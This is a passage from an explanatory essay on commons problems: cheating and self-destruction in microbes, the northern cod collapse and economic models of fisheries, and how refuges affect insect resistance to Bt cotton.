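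*P. aeruginosa* nevertheless persists in nature, and some of its defences against cheats had little chance to work in this experiment. Producers can poison cheats with cyanide, but the experiments that showed this used closed cultures, where the poison builds up, whereas a chemostat dilutes it. The species can also live on certain nutrients that it processes inside the cell under the control of *lasR*. A cheat without that gene avoids making the enzyme but also loses the use of these nutrients, which the gelatin did not provide. Starting with 10 per cent cheats may also have left too little time for better producers to evolve.

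### Spores, mats and acid

When *Myxococcus xanthus*, a soil bacterium, runs out of food, tens of thousands of cells gather into a mound called a fruiting body. A small minority become spores, which can survive until food returns, and the rest die or remain ordinary cells. Some mutants, called cheats, make few spores by themselves but more than their share in a mixed group. Once cheats are common, the group may make too few spores to survive the next famine. *Competitive fates of bacterial social parasites*, a 2003 paper by Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer, reported that some cheats persisted and others caused their own extinction. According to *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms*, cheats have repeatedly spread quickly in laboratory experiments with this species, in some cases causing large crashes and even extinctions. In *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, which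 forms floating mats, cells that contributed nothing to the structure made the mat fall apart early.

A population can also destroy itself without containing any cheats. In *Ecological suicide in microbes*, Ratzke, Denk and Gore (2018) grew a soil bacterium of the genus *Paenibacillus* in a medium with 1 per cent glucose. As the cells fed, they released acids that lowered the medium's pH from neutral to about 4, which is too acidic for them to survive. Within 24 hours the researchers could find no living cells. Adding enough buffer, a substance that resists changes in acidity, saved the whole population, which confirmed that acid had caused the deaths.

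Denser cultures acidify the medium faster. At an intermediate buffer concentration, cultures that started dense died within a day, while sparse ones grew and survived. Slowing growth could therefore help. Cultures survived when they had less sugar, or with moderate doses of salt, alcohol or the antibiotic kanamycin, all of which kill the bacteria at higher doses.

Ratzke and colleagues screened 119 soil bacterial strains to find out how common this is, and tested those that changed the pH most. Five of the 21 strains in their final count died with little buffer and grew with more. That is about a quarter of the strongest acid and alkali producers, and a much smaller share of soil bacteria in general.

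One proposed explanation is that rapid feeding benefits the individual cell even though it ruins the medium, because a cell that slowed down would bear the full disadvantage of its restraint. If so, the deaths could be the end point of evolutionary suicide. The experiment did not test this idea, which would require slow and fast feeders to compete in the same vessel. Normal strains of several *Burkholderia* species protect themselves by using quorum sensing to change their metabolism before the damage becomes fatal, while mutants that cannot sense their neighbours die.

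### Yeast that keep one per cent

Budding yeast, the species used in baking, faces much the same problem as *P. aeruginosa* but often solves it. Yeast cells prefer simple sugars, so to live on sucrose they make an enzyme, invertase, that splits it into glucose and fructose. The enzyme sits between the cell's membrane and its outer wall, and the cell that makes it captures only about 1 per cent of the sugar released, while the rest diffuses away to other cells.

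Jeff Gore and colleagues mixed producers with cheats that make no invertase. In most cases, the two strains settled into a stable mixture (Allen and Nowak 2013, *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies*). The 1 per cent of the sugar that producers keep for themselves makes this possible, because a little extra sugar helps a starving cell far more than a well-fed one.

Suppose, for illustration, that a cell's growth equals the square root of the sugar it gets, that a producer keeps 1 unit for itself, and that making invertase reduces its growth by 0.2. If the surrounding liquid supplies no sugar, the private unit adds 1 to the producer's growth, five times what it loses by making invertase. If the liquid supplies 100 units, the private unit adds only 0.05, so the cheat grows faster. The two types grow equally fast at 5.76 units. Producers therefore gain on cheats when cheats are common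 and sugar is short, and lose ground when producers are common and sugar is plentiful. In the *P. aeruginosa* model, a producer keeps nothing extra, so scarcity never gives it an advantage over cheats.

Producers can die out even when they keep some of the sugar they make. In *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics* (2013), Sanchez and Gore grew yeast in repeated rounds, diluting the culture into fresh sucrose each time. Even cultures made up only of producers died out if they started with too few cells, because a sparse population releases too little sugar to support itself. Mixed cultures with enough producers spiralled towards a stable mix of producers and cheats, but those with too few cells or too few producers collapsed. Technology Networks' report *Cheaters lessen colony survival under stress in yeast experiment* says that cheats also made colonies less likely to survive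 stress, so a mixture that lasts in steady conditions may fail in harsher ones.

When a population is divided in space, a collapse can help producers recover. Moreno-Fenoll, Cavaliere and colleagues (2017) showed this in *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks can rescue cooperation in microbial populations*, using engineered bacteria that needed a shared compound to survive a lethal stress.

### Slime moulds that cannot opt out

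The slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum* lives as single cells that gather into a fruiting body, part of which becomes a stalk that helps the spores disperse. Cells in the stalk leave no offspring, so a strain in a mixed group bears the whole cost of the cells it puts there but shares the benefit with the other strains. Belcher, Madgwick and colleagues (2022), in *Developmental constraints enforce altruism and avert the tragedy of the commons*, calculated how much a strain should contribute if it makes up a share *r* of the group. With *b* for the benefit of the stalk and *c* for its cost, the best contribution is

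½(1/*c* − 1/(*br*)),

or nothing at all when *r* is below *c*/*b*.

Experiments with three strains at a time gave a best fit of *b* = 12 and *c* = 1. With these values, if cells judged their share of the group perfectly, a strain on its own should put 46 per cent of its cells into the stalk, one of four equal strains 33 per cent, one of ten about 8 per cent, and one of twelve or more none. A strain has less incentive to contribute when it gets a smaller share of the benefit, just as a herdsman has less reason to limit his grazing when he bears a smaller share of the damage.

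Belcher and colleagues then mixed as many as 20 strains in equal parts and estimated their contributions to the stalk from the number of spores, since cells that become spores are not part of it. Contributions fell as the number of strains rose, and more fruiting bodies toppled over. But contributions levelled off above zero, and even the groups with the most strains built stalks.

The way the cells develop explains this. Future spore cells release substances that push cells to join the stalk, and future stalk cells break those substances down. If too few cells head for the stalk, the substances accumulate and force some future spore cells to become stalk cells instead. About 29 per cent of cells in mixed groups showed activity of both spore and stalk genes, the expected sign of switching, compared with about 4 per cent in single-strain groups. A strain that made up 5 per cent of a group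 also contributed more to the stalk when the rest consisted of 19 equally small strains than when the rest was one large strain, which would have built most of the stalk anyway.

This enforcement is weak. In the fitted model, a group whose strains would otherwise all contribute nothing reaches only 15 per cent of the best level. Belcher and colleagues think the mechanism evolved to correct errors in the proportions of single-strain fruiting bodies, which make up about three-quarters of fruiting bodies in nature. A mutant that ignored the substances could avoid becoming stalk when mixed with other strains, but it would presumably lose that correction when it built a fruiting body alone.

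## Fisheries: competing fleets and the single owner

Unlike bacteria and slime moulds, people who fish can count the stock, forecast next year's catch and sign treaties, so fisheries show how much foresight helps. They also allow a comparison between many competing users and a *sole owner*, a single decision-maker who controls all use of a resource. The northern cod stock off Newfoundland collapsed even after it passed from competition between nations to something close to single control.

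### The northern cod

Northern cod live off Labrador and eastern Newfoundland, where people fished them for centuries with hooks, nets and traps. In the 1950s and 1960s, trawlers that could process and freeze fish at sea arrived from the Soviet Union, Spain, Portugal and other countries. They fished the offshore grounds where cod gather in winter, and no single government could limit the total catch there. Catches peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026). The spawning stock (the combined weight of the mature fish) declined from the early 1960s until the late 1970s.

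In 1977 Canada took control of fishing within 200 nautical miles of its coast. This put most of the cod stock under one national regulator, although foreign ships could still fish the edges of the Grand Bank beyond that limit. The government aimed to let boats take about a fifth of the fishable cod each year, and Canadian companies enlarged their trawler fleets. The spawning stock recovered during the 1980s, and the quota for 1988 was 266,000 tonnes. The stock then crashed, and the government closed the fishery in July 1992, which put about 30,000 people out of work.

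Ministers expected the closure to last two years, but it lasted thirty-two, with small inshore fisheries open in most of those years. The commercial fishery reopened in 2024 with a limit of 21,317 tonnes on catches of all kinds, and the government doubled the limit a year later. In June 2026 it raised quotas by another 55 per cent, as VOCM's *DFO says Northern Cod in 'Healthy Zone,' Quotas Increased in 2J-3KL* (2026) reported. The assessment puts the chance that the stock will shrink by 2029 at 44 per cent if catches rise by half, compared with 36 per cent at the previous level and 21 per cent with no fishing.

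Fisheries and Oceans Canada estimates the spawning stock at 542,000 tonnes at the start of 2026, with a likely range of 423,000 to 696,000. It gives a 70 per cent probability that the stock is in the "healthy zone", which begins at 80 per cent of the stock that would support the *maximum sustainable yield*, the largest harvest a stock can replace indefinitely.

The label somewhat overstates the cod's recovery. The department has repeatedly lowered its estimate of the stock needed for that yield, and it acknowledges that the cod's status has improved more than their total weight. Oceana Canada's *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn't Mean Recovery* goes further and denies that the cod have meaningfully increased. The department's figures do show an increase, from 338,000 tonnes in 2024 to 542,000 in 2026, but to get stable estimates the assessors had to leave out tag returns since 2020, which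 conflicted with the surveys and catches for reasons they have not established.

Neighbouring stocks have done worse. The cod off Newfoundland's south coast are at their lowest level on record and show no sign of recovery, according to Fagan (2026) in *New Data on 3Ps Cod Stock Shows Lowest Levels in History*. Cod in the northern Gulf of St. Lawrence have been in the "critical zone" since 1990, and an update by Fisheries and Oceans Canada (2026) put them at 30 per cent of the level needed to leave it.

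### Competition and scientific error

The decline before 1977 fits Hardin's arithmetic of a commons, with fishing nations in place of herdsmen.

Competition between countries explains less of the second collapse, because by then Canada set the quota and Canadian boats took most of the catch. Government scientists had overestimated the stock. They relied partly on trawlers' hourly catch, assuming it would fall as fish became scarcer. But cod crowd together, and skippers with improving equipment knew where to find them, so catch rates stayed high while the stock shrank. Quotas meant to equal a fifth of the stock were therefore a much larger share of it. Inshore fishermen, who wait for the cod to come to them, complained from the mid-1980s that their catches were falling.

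By early 1989 the scientists had recognised the error and advised a quota of about 125,000 tonnes. The minister set it at 235,000 because a deeper cut would have closed fish plants and put people out of work, and even a government that controls a stock answers to voters who need this year's wages. Ignorance therefore cannot explain the overfishing in the last three years before the closure.

Fisheries and Oceans Canada also describes extreme cold at the time, and the capelin, a small fish that cod eat, collapsed in 1991. In the department's model, the natural death rate of cod aged five and over rose from below 0.4 a year to a peak of 2.5 around 1992–94. At that rate, fewer than one fish in ten survives the year. Such models can count unrecorded catches as natural deaths, although this one makes some allowance for incomplete reporting. Cold and hunger probably hastened the cod's collapse,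 but the stock was already under heavy pressure from fishing. For most of the period from the 1950s to the 1980s, fishing killed more of these older cod than natural causes did.

The northern cod case therefore shows that ending most foreign competition is not enough to protect a stock when the regulator overestimates it and then hesitates to cut the quota. It does not show how well-informed users would behave, but economists have modeled this for fisheries with anything from a single owner to an unlimited number of boats.

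### Boats enter until the profit is gone

In 1954 the Canadian economist H. Scott Gordon explained what happens under *open access*, where anyone may use a commons without limit or permission. As long as fishing pays better than other work, more boats join. Each new boat reduces the stock and everyone else's catch. Boats stop joining only when there is no profit left.

Suppose a fishing ground can hold 100,000 tonnes of fish. The stock grows by up to 30 per cent a year when it is small, and more slowly as the ground fills up. Each boat catches 1 per cent of the stock a year, sells its catch for $1,000 a tonne and costs $200,000 a year to run. Once the stock reaches a steady size, the results are as follows.

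| Boats | Stock (tonnes) | Total catch per year (tonnes) | Total profit per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 60,000 | 7,200 | $4.8 million |
| 15 | 50,000 | 7,500 | $4.5 million |
| 24 | 20,000 | 4,800 | none |

The fishery makes the most money with 12 boats, each of which earns $400,000. A thirteenth boat would earn about $367,000, so its owner has good reason to join. But it would also reduce the earnings of the other twelve by about $33,000 each, or $400,000 in total, which is more than it would earn. Boats keep joining until there are 24, at which point the fishery makes no profit and lands a third less fish than it did with 12.

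The stock at which profit disappears equals the yearly cost of a boat divided by the product of the price of fish and the share of the stock that one boat catches in a year. Like the resource level in the consumer model of evolutionary suicide, it does not depend on how fast the resource grows. Sonar that doubled every boat's catch rate would raise every boat's profit at first, but more boats would join, and the stock would eventually settle at 10,000 tonnes instead of 20,000.

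Even so, *The Rule of Capture and the Economic Dynamics of Natural Resource Use* (Johnston, 2005) argues that open access does not generally lead to extinction. In the example, boats lose money and leave if the stock drops below 20,000 tonnes. This protects the fish only if the stock's collapse threshold is below 20,000 tonnes. Scarce fish must also be expensive to catch, but trawlers could still find the last dense shoals of northern cod quite cheaply.

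### Fleets that look ahead

The boat owners in this example respond only to current profit. During the international fishing disputes of the 1970s, the economists David Levhari and Leonard Mirman asked how two countries would share a fish stock if each planned ahead and allowed for the other's plans. They published their answer in *The Great Fish War* (1980). Others extended the model to any number of fleets, and *Strategic Exploitation of a Common-Property Resource under Uncertainty* (Antoniadou, Koulovatianos and Mirman, 2012) gives the general formula for each fleet's catch.

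Measure the stock so that its unfished level is 1. If the fleets leave an amount *y* in the sea, the stock regrows to *yᵃ* by the next season, where *a* lies between 0 and 1. Each fleet values its catch by the logarithm, so doubling a small catch counts as much as doubling a large one, and it counts next season's benefit at *b* times this season's. When every fleet takes the catch that is best for it given what the others do, *N* fleets together leave the fraction

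*ab*/(*N* − (*N* − 1)*ab*)

of the stock each season. The results below use *a* = 5/6 and *b* = 0.96, so that *ab* = 0.8.

| Fleets | Share of the stock left each season | Long-run stock (unfished = 100) | Total catch per season |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 33 | 6.6 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 13 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.2 | 0.14 |

If two fleets fished as a single owner, each would catch 3.3 per season in the long run. As rivals, they catch 2.2 each, even though both know exactly how the stock grows and what the other will do.

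A fleet that leaves extra fish in the sea has to share them next season. With two fleets, the rival takes about 17 per cent of the extra fish. With ten, each fleet takes only 7 per cent of the stock, but a fleet's nine rivals together take 64 per cent of the extra fish it leaves, so it has little reason to leave them.

Foresight leads to some restraint, since fleets that cared nothing about the future (*b* = 0) would leave no fish. But even if the ten fleets valued next season as much as this one, the share they leave would rise only from 0.29 to 0.33. A sole owner with *b* = 0.96 leaves 0.80, so in this model the number of fleets matters far more than any further gain in patience.

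These fleets respond to the size of the stock and ignore how their rivals behaved in the past. *The Great Fish War: A Cooperative Solution* (1982) and Cave's *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game* (1987) consider fleets that remember and can retaliate. Suppose ten fleets agree to take 2 per cent of the stock each, which adds up to the sole owner's catch, and to return to unrestrained competition for good if anyone takes more. A cheat can gain most by taking about 16 per cent in one season, eight times its share. Its catches then decline to about a fiftieth of what it would have caught under the agreement. With *b* = 0.96, the future loss easily outweighs the gain, so the agreement holds.

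In theory, the threat works because every fleet sees the cheating and carries out the punishment. At sea, a bad breeding year can look like overfishing by a rival, and boats can hide part of their catch. The punishment also ruins the fleets that impose it, so after a breach they would be tempted to forgive the cheat and start again. If the cheat expects that, the threat no longer deters cheating. Cave therefore also looked for agreements that would survive such renegotiation.

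### When the owner would rather have the money

A sole owner has no rivals to take the fish it leaves. Economists had argued that such an owner would never reduce a stock below the level that gives the maximum sustainable yield. In 1973 the mathematician Colin Clark showed that it might do so, and that in some cases it "might actually prefer extermination to conservation".

Clark treated the stock as an investment. A tonne of fish left in the sea earns a return by breeding, and a tonne sold earns interest in the bank. The owner keeps fishing until the two returns are equal. A stock of size *x* grows by *rx*(1 − *x*/*K*) a year, where *K* is its unfished level and *r* is its growth rate when small, so one more tonne adds *r*(1 − 2*x*/*K*) to yearly growth. Let *d* be the *discount rate*, the yearly rate at which a decision-maker counts future gains as worth less than present ones. If fish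 cost almost nothing to catch, the owner sets the two rates equal and keeps the stock at

(*K*/2)(1 − *d*/*r*).

The maximum sustainable yield comes from a stock of *K*/2, where an extra tonne of fish adds nothing to growth. An owner who discounts the future at all therefore keeps a smaller stock. With a discount rate of 5 per cent and a growth rate of 30 per cent, the owner keeps 42 per cent of *K*. If the growth rate is no higher than the discount rate, the formula gives a stock of zero, so killing every animal is the most profitable choice.

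Clark applied this to blue whales. Their numbers can grow by perhaps 4 to 5 per cent a year at most (Onofri and Nunes, 2015, *Microeconomic framework for the economics of whales*), which is less than many investments pay. If an ocean can hold 100,000 whales and their maximum growth rate is 4 per cent, the most they can replace is 1,000 a year, when the population is 50,000. An owner with no competitors and a perfect understanding of the whales would earn more by killing all 50,000 and investing the proceeds at 5 per cent, which would return the value of 2,500 whales every year, for ever.

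The calculation assumes that the price of whales would not fall if the owner sold 50,000 at once, and that the last whale would cost no more to catch than the first. It leaves out any value people place on living whales, which earns a whaling company nothing.

### Why scarce fish are usually worth leaving

In *Economics of overexploitation revisited*, Grafton, Kompas and Hilborn (2007) challenged the assumption about costs. When fish are scarce, boats burn more fuel and spend more time at sea for each fish they catch, so leaving fish in the water makes the others cheaper to catch. The owner gains this saving as well as the stock's growth. The saving considerably changes the result for the fishing ground described earlier.

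| Discount rate | Stock the owner keeps if catching is free (% of *K*) | Stock the owner keeps if each boat costs $200,000 a year (% of *K*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 60 |
| 5% | 42 | 55 |
| 10% | 33 | 50 |
| 30% | 0 | 37 |

At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the owner now keeps more fish than the maximum sustainable yield requires, and even at 30 per cent a substantial stock survives. Grafton and colleagues also found that the most profitable stock was larger than the one that gives the maximum sustainable yield in models of four real fisheries: bigeye and yellowfin tuna in the western and central Pacific, and northern tiger prawns and orange roughy in Australia. The orange roughy is the most telling case because it grows slowly, as whales do. Once stocks had recovered to the target level, boats could land the same catch or slightly less with 20 to 30 per cent less effort, according to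 the University of Washington's *Contrarian approach could mean more fish* (2007).

How much protection this gives depends on how steeply costs rise. If whales grow at 4.5 per cent, the owner's discount rate is 5 per cent, and whaling is as expensive, relative to the value of the catch, as fishing in the example, the owner keeps 36 per cent of the unfished population. If whaling costs a twentieth as much, the owner keeps about 5 per cent, which could easily be below a collapse threshold. Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, showed that when there is a threshold, a sole owner who starts with a small enough stock may do best to harvest it to extinction at any discount rate, because waiting for it to recover costs too much.

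In *Limits to the Privatization of Fishery Resources*, Clark, Munro and Sumaila (2010) insisted that fears of extinction under private ownership are "not baseless". Kompas, Hilborn and Grafton defended their own results in a comment on that paper. Clark and colleagues then worked out when extinction can be the most profitable course in their opponents' model. The answer depends on how much the catch grows when the number of boats and the number of fish both double. If the catch more than doubles, a sole owner never profits from extinction. If it doubles or less than doubles, some combination of prices, costs and discount rates makes extinction the most profitable course. For one of the four fisheries that Grafton and colleagues studied, their estimates imply that the catch exactly doubles.

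The disagreement is mostly about how common the dangerous cases are. In *Maximum economic yield*, Grafton, Kompas and colleagues (2010) tested many combinations of conditions, including discount rates above the growth rate, and found that the most profitable stock is a sustainable target in a wide range of them. The exceptions are most likely among animals that gather in dense shoals, because boats can catch the last of them almost as easily as the first. Shoaling kept catch rates high for northern cod, which hid the decline from scientists and kept fishing worthwhile.

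### Catch shares

Few fisheries have a sole owner, but many governments have tried to give a group of boats a similar incentive. Under *catch shares*, scientists recommend a total limit for the year, and each boat, company or community holds a fixed percentage of it, which it can often sell. Iceland, New Zealand, Australia and Alaska adopted such systems early. Sullum argues in *One fish, ten fish* that the rights are worth more when their holders use them with restraint. A secure share also removes the need to race other boats to the fish. Hilborn told the University of Washington that fishing for maximum profit will work in practice only where boats or groups have an assigned catch.

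Catch shares can give fishing companies a reason to support a sensible catch limit, but someone still has to inspect the landings. If the regulator lowers the total limit by 100 tonnes, a company with a 5 per cent share gives up 5 tonnes now and later receives 5 per cent of the extra fish. Its loss and gain are both 5 per cent of a sole owner's, so it has reason to support a careful limit. But if it secretly lands 100 tonnes too many, it keeps all 100 and bears only 5 per cent of the damage.

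In 2008, Christopher Costello, Steven Gaines and John Lynham examined the results of catch shares using records of 11,135 fisheries from 1950 to 2003, of which 121 had adopted them. They counted a fishery as collapsed when its catch fell below a tenth of its past maximum. By 2003, fisheries with catch shares were about half as likely to have collapsed as the rest. Catches are a rough guide to the number of fish, since they also fall when a regulator cuts the quota. Governments also did not choose fisheries for catch shares at random, and the healthier ones may have been easier to reform. The researchers compared similar fisheries to reduce this problem, but it may remain.

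Critics doubt that ownership deserves the credit. NAMA, an organisation that campaigns for small-scale fishing in the north-east United States, describes setting a scientific catch limit and assigning catches under it as a simple tool, to which advocates have attached an ideology of private property. The economist Daniel Bromley (2009) argues that governments failed to manage their fish and then used privatisation to abandon the task. The case of northern cod gives both critics some support. Canada's large offshore companies held individual shares of the cod quota from the early 1980s, but the shares could not save the stock because the total limit was far too high.

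The Center for Progressive Reform raises two further objections. First, fishers have a reason to throw back fish that would count against someone else's share, and those fish may die without appearing in the records. Second, people with capital can buy up the rights, while poorer fishers lose access to waters they have traditionally used. The second objection is more about fairness than the survival of the fish, but a system that local people regard as unjust may also be harder to enforce.

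### Where stocks have recovered

Broader evidence favours active management, with or without catch shares. In 2020 Ray Hilborn and colleagues compiled trends for the fish stocks that scientists regularly assess, which supply about half of the world's reported marine catch. On average these stocks were growing and had reached the usual target levels. In regions with less developed management, boats took about three times as large a share of the fish each year as in regions with more developed management, and stocks were about half as abundant.

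The Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO) covers a wider range of stocks and reports less encouraging results. The share of stocks fished sustainably has fallen to a new low of 62.4 per cent, according to Mongabay's *Aquatic animal and terrestrial meat trades now almost on par* (2026), which leaves 37.6 per cent overfished. Two years earlier, the sustainable share was 64.5 per cent. MSC (2026), a body that certifies sustainable fisheries, notes that the FAO now uses a new method and includes more stocks, so these changes may account for some of the decline.

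That percentage counts every stock equally, regardless of size. Larger fisheries tend to do better. World Fishing reported that the FAO's 2025 review traced 77.2 per cent of landings to sustainable stocks. Conditions vary widely by region. Citing the same review in Science Africa, Atieno reports that more than 85 per cent of stocks are in good condition off the Pacific coast of the United States and Canada and around Australia and New Zealand. Over half the stocks off north-west Africa are overfished, with little sign of recovery.

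Those successful countries all have the money for scientific surveys, patrols and payments to crews who have to stay ashore while a stock recovers. Their wealth may also reduce the pressure to fish, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of management. It does show that modern fishing need not ruin its stocks, since some of the world's best-equipped fleets work the waters where fish are doing well.

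## Resistance to insecticidal cotton and to antibiotics

Farmers who use an insecticide and doctors who prescribe an antibiotic also draw on a commons, the insects or bacteria that the treatment can still kill. Each use kills susceptible organisms and spares resistant ones, whose descendants spread to other people's fields and patients. Each user therefore bears only a small share of the harm from the resistance they promote.

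Evolving resistance benefits the pest or bacterial population, so it is not evolutionary suicide. It harms the people who relied on insecticidal cotton or antibiotics, and they can agree on rules to delay it.

Cotton is an unusually good test of such rules because farmers in several countries have used the same technology against the same pest under different rules. The pink bollworm is a caterpillar that eats the seeds inside cotton bolls, where sprays hardly reach it. Bt cotton carries genes from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* and makes a protein that destroys the caterpillar's gut. Farmers in 18 countries planted 25 million hectares of Bt cotton in 2019, or 77 per cent of the world's cotton (Fabrick, Li and colleagues, 2023, *Molecular Genetic Basis of Lab- and Field-Selected Bt Resistance in Pink Bollworm*). When Bt crops went on sale in 1996, some experts predicted that pests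 could become resistant within three years (Tabashnik, 2025, *Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Bt Crops*).

### How a refuge delays resistance

The main defence is a *refuge*, a plot of ordinary cotton where susceptible insects can breed. It works best when resistance is recessive. Each insect inherits one copy of the relevant gene from each parent. Let *r* be the version that confers resistance and *s* the normal one. If resistance is recessive, only *rr* insects survive on Bt cotton.

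Suppose 1 in 100 copies of the gene is *r*, and a region has a million caterpillars. About 100 of them are *rr*, 19,800 are *rs* and the rest are *ss*. If all the cotton is Bt cotton, only the 100 *rr* insects survive. They can mate only with one another, so the whole next generation is resistant.

Now suppose 20 per cent of the cotton is ordinary. About 80 *rr* moths emerge from the Bt cotton, and 200,000 moths, nearly all *ss*, emerge from the refuge. So almost every resistant moth mates with a susceptible one and has *rs* offspring, which die if they hatch on Bt cotton. The share of *r* copies rises only from 1 to 1.04 per cent.

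| Share of cotton left as a refuge | Generations until most insects are resistant, if resistance is recessive | The same, if resistance is dominant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 5% | 9 | 2 |
| 20% | 31 | 3 |

The last column assumes that one copy of *r* is enough for an insect to survive. That depends partly on the plant, because *rs* insects that a strong dose of toxin would kill may survive a weak one. Refuges therefore work much better with plants that make a lot of toxin.

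The table also assumes that resistant insects thrive on any cotton, which real ones do not. In experiments with Arizona strains, resistant bollworms did only 46 per cent as well as susceptible ones on ordinary cotton. On Bt cotton, they did 16 per cent as well as susceptible insects do on ordinary cotton. If a share *R* of the cotton is ordinary, susceptible insects multiply in proportion to *R*, and resistant ones in proportion to 0.46*R* + 0.16(1 − *R*). A refuge of ordinary cotton therefore reverses resistance, rather than only delaying it, when *R* is above about 23 per cent. At 20 per cent, resistant insects multiply only about a tenth faster than susceptible ones. At 5 per cent, they multiply three and a half times as fast.

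### Refuges and sterile moths in the United States

The gene variant that makes pink bollworms resistant to Bt cotton became less common in Arizona in 1998 and did not return to its 1997 level. Bt cotton had seemed likely to fail there soon, because the insect has five generations a year and feeds mainly on cotton. Tests in 1997 had put the variant at 16 per cent of gene copies, a surprisingly high figure that the researchers never managed to explain.

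Farmers had planted plenty of refuges. *A Primer for Using Transgenic Insecticidal Cotton in Developing Countries* says the law required refuges of at least 5 per cent of the area of each Bt field. *Long-term evaluation of compliance with refuge requirements for Bt cotton*, which mapped the fields from 1998 to 2003, reports overall compliance above 88 per cent in five of the six years. But ordinary cotton made up more than 25 per cent of the state's crop every year from 1996 to 2005, far more than the legal minimum. The rule therefore explains only part of the protection, and much of it presumably came from farmers who had not yet switched to Bt cotton on all their land.

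In 2006, Arizona began to replace refuges with sterile moths. A resistant moth that mates with a sterile one leaves no offspring, so sterile moths can slow the spread of resistance without refuges of ordinary cotton. Regulators allowed farmers to plant Bt cotton everywhere, and aircraft released 11.4 billion sterile moths over the state by 2014. Tabashnik reports that inspectors found no larvae in 86,413 bolls of ordinary cotton between 2010 and 2018, when the Department of Agriculture declared the pest eradicated from the country's cotton-growing areas. He estimates that farmers saved $192 million from 2014 to 2019.

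Eradicating the insect removed the incentive problem, since farmers cannot use up the susceptibility of a pest that is gone. It also took a great deal of money and years of cooperation among growers, seed companies, universities and government agencies. Few cotton-growing countries could afford the same programme.

### Unplanted refuges in India

India approved Bt cotton in 2002 and told farmers to plant ordinary cotton on 20 per cent of the area or in five border rows, whichever was larger. Seed companies had to supply each packet of Bt seed with a small packet of ordinary seed, which most farmers did not plant.

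Researchers found resistance to the first toxin, Cry1Ac, in pink bollworms collected in the western state of Gujarat in 2008. Cotton with a second toxin, Cry2Ab, had been on sale since 2006, and by 2015 pink bollworms in many areas were resistant to both. Naik, Kumbhare and colleagues (2018), in *Field-evolved resistance of pink bollworm, Pectinophora gossypiella*, surveyed 38 districts between 2010 and 2017 and found no larvae on Bt cotton in northern India. Farther south, in the district of Ballari, farmers suffered "massive yield losses" from the pest that Bt cotton was meant to control, according to *Sustainable agriculture and GM crops*.

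A refuge is a bad deal for the individual farmer. The average Indian cotton farm has about 1.5 hectares, so a 20 per cent refuge exposes 0.3 hectares to the bollworm. The farmer bears all of that loss, but the susceptible moths spread and help keep the neighbours' Bt cotton effective too.

Free riding is only part of the explanation. *Mistranslating refuge crops* (Najork and Keck, 2022) reports a 2019 survey of 457 farming households in the state of Telangana. In the survey, 56 per cent of the farmers said they did not plant a refuge, and the true figure may be higher because people tend to under-report breaking rules. Asked why, 45 per cent of those who did not plant one said that ordinary cotton yielded little or did not grow, 26 per cent that refuges were useless or attracted pests, and 27 per cent that they had not heard of the rule. Only 2 per cent said that nobody else planted one.

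Information seems to have led more farmers to plant refuges, but not enough of them. Najork and Keck sorted the farmers into two groups, largely by what they knew about refuges. In the uninformed group, 99 per cent planted none, compared with 35 per cent in the informed group, which also had more schooling and grew a wider range of crops.

Najork and Keck place most of the blame on the government. In 2009, regulators allowed pigeon peas as a refuge, although the pink bollworm does not live on them. In 2011, they cut the required refuge from 20 per cent to 5 per cent, partly because other countries had reduced or abolished theirs. The United States had done so while releasing billions of sterile moths, which India was not.

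Since 2020, seed companies have had to mix the 5 per cent of ordinary seed into the bag, so a farmer who buys approved seed can no longer avoid planting it. This solves the compliance problem but leaves the refuge small. Some maize seed in the United States also contains only 5 per cent ordinary seed, and Tabashnik has warned that this may be too little.

The rule also depends on farmers buying approved seed. *25% of cotton acres in India now grows illegal seed* (Jha, 2026) reports a study that found unapproved herbicide-tolerant cotton on 24 to 30 per cent of India's cotton area in the 2025–26 season. Sales of the approved two-toxin seed had fallen by 22 per cent since 2022. Seed-industry associations, which lose business to the illegal trade, supported the study. About 42 per cent of the samples contained Vip3A, an insecticidal gene that India has never approved. Vip3A does little against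 the pink bollworm, but its unregulated use could breed resistance in other pests before farmers can use it legally.

### An accidental refuge in China

China required no refuges of ordinary cotton. Bt cotton there was aimed mainly at the cotton bollworm, a caterpillar that eats many crops and so finds natural refuges in the surrounding fields. The pink bollworm, by contrast, eats almost nothing but cotton. In the Yangtze River Valley, where millions of small farmers grow cotton, Bt cotton spread from 9 per cent of the cotton area in 2000 to 94 per cent in 2009.

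Resistance began to emerge as the ordinary cotton disappeared. Wan, Huang and colleagues (2012), in *Increased Frequency of Pink Bollworm Resistance to Bt Toxin Cry1Ac in China*, fed caterpillars a dose of toxin that kills susceptible ones. Between 2005 and 2007, no caterpillars from any of the 24 field populations tested survived. Between 2008 and 2010, some survived from 15 of 27 populations, although the median survival rate was only 1.6 per cent.

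Seed companies then began selling cheaper, second-generation seed. Hybrids of Bt and ordinary cotton grow well, but workers must pollinate each flower by hand to make them. Seed from hybrids that pollinate themselves cost farmers about 35 per cent less. Each hybrid has one copy of the Bt gene, so a quarter of the offspring it produces this way inherit no copy and make no toxin. Farmers who bought this seed therefore planted a refuge of about 25 per cent, scattered at random through their fields.

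Ordinary plants rose from about 12 per cent of the region's cotton in 2009 to between 25 and 27 per cent in 2011–15. Wan, Xu and colleagues (2017) found that resistance at 17 sites over eleven years rose before the mixed seed became widespread and fell afterwards, as reported in *Hybridizing transgenic Bt cotton with non-Bt cotton counters resistance in pink bollworm*. Genetic tests of nearly 20,000 insects supported this result. Seven known resistance variants declined from 1.05 per cent of gene copies in 2012 to 0.46 per cent in 2015, according to *Bt resistance alleles in field populations of pink bollworm from China* (2020). At the lower frequency, random mating would produce about two *rr* insects in every 100,000.

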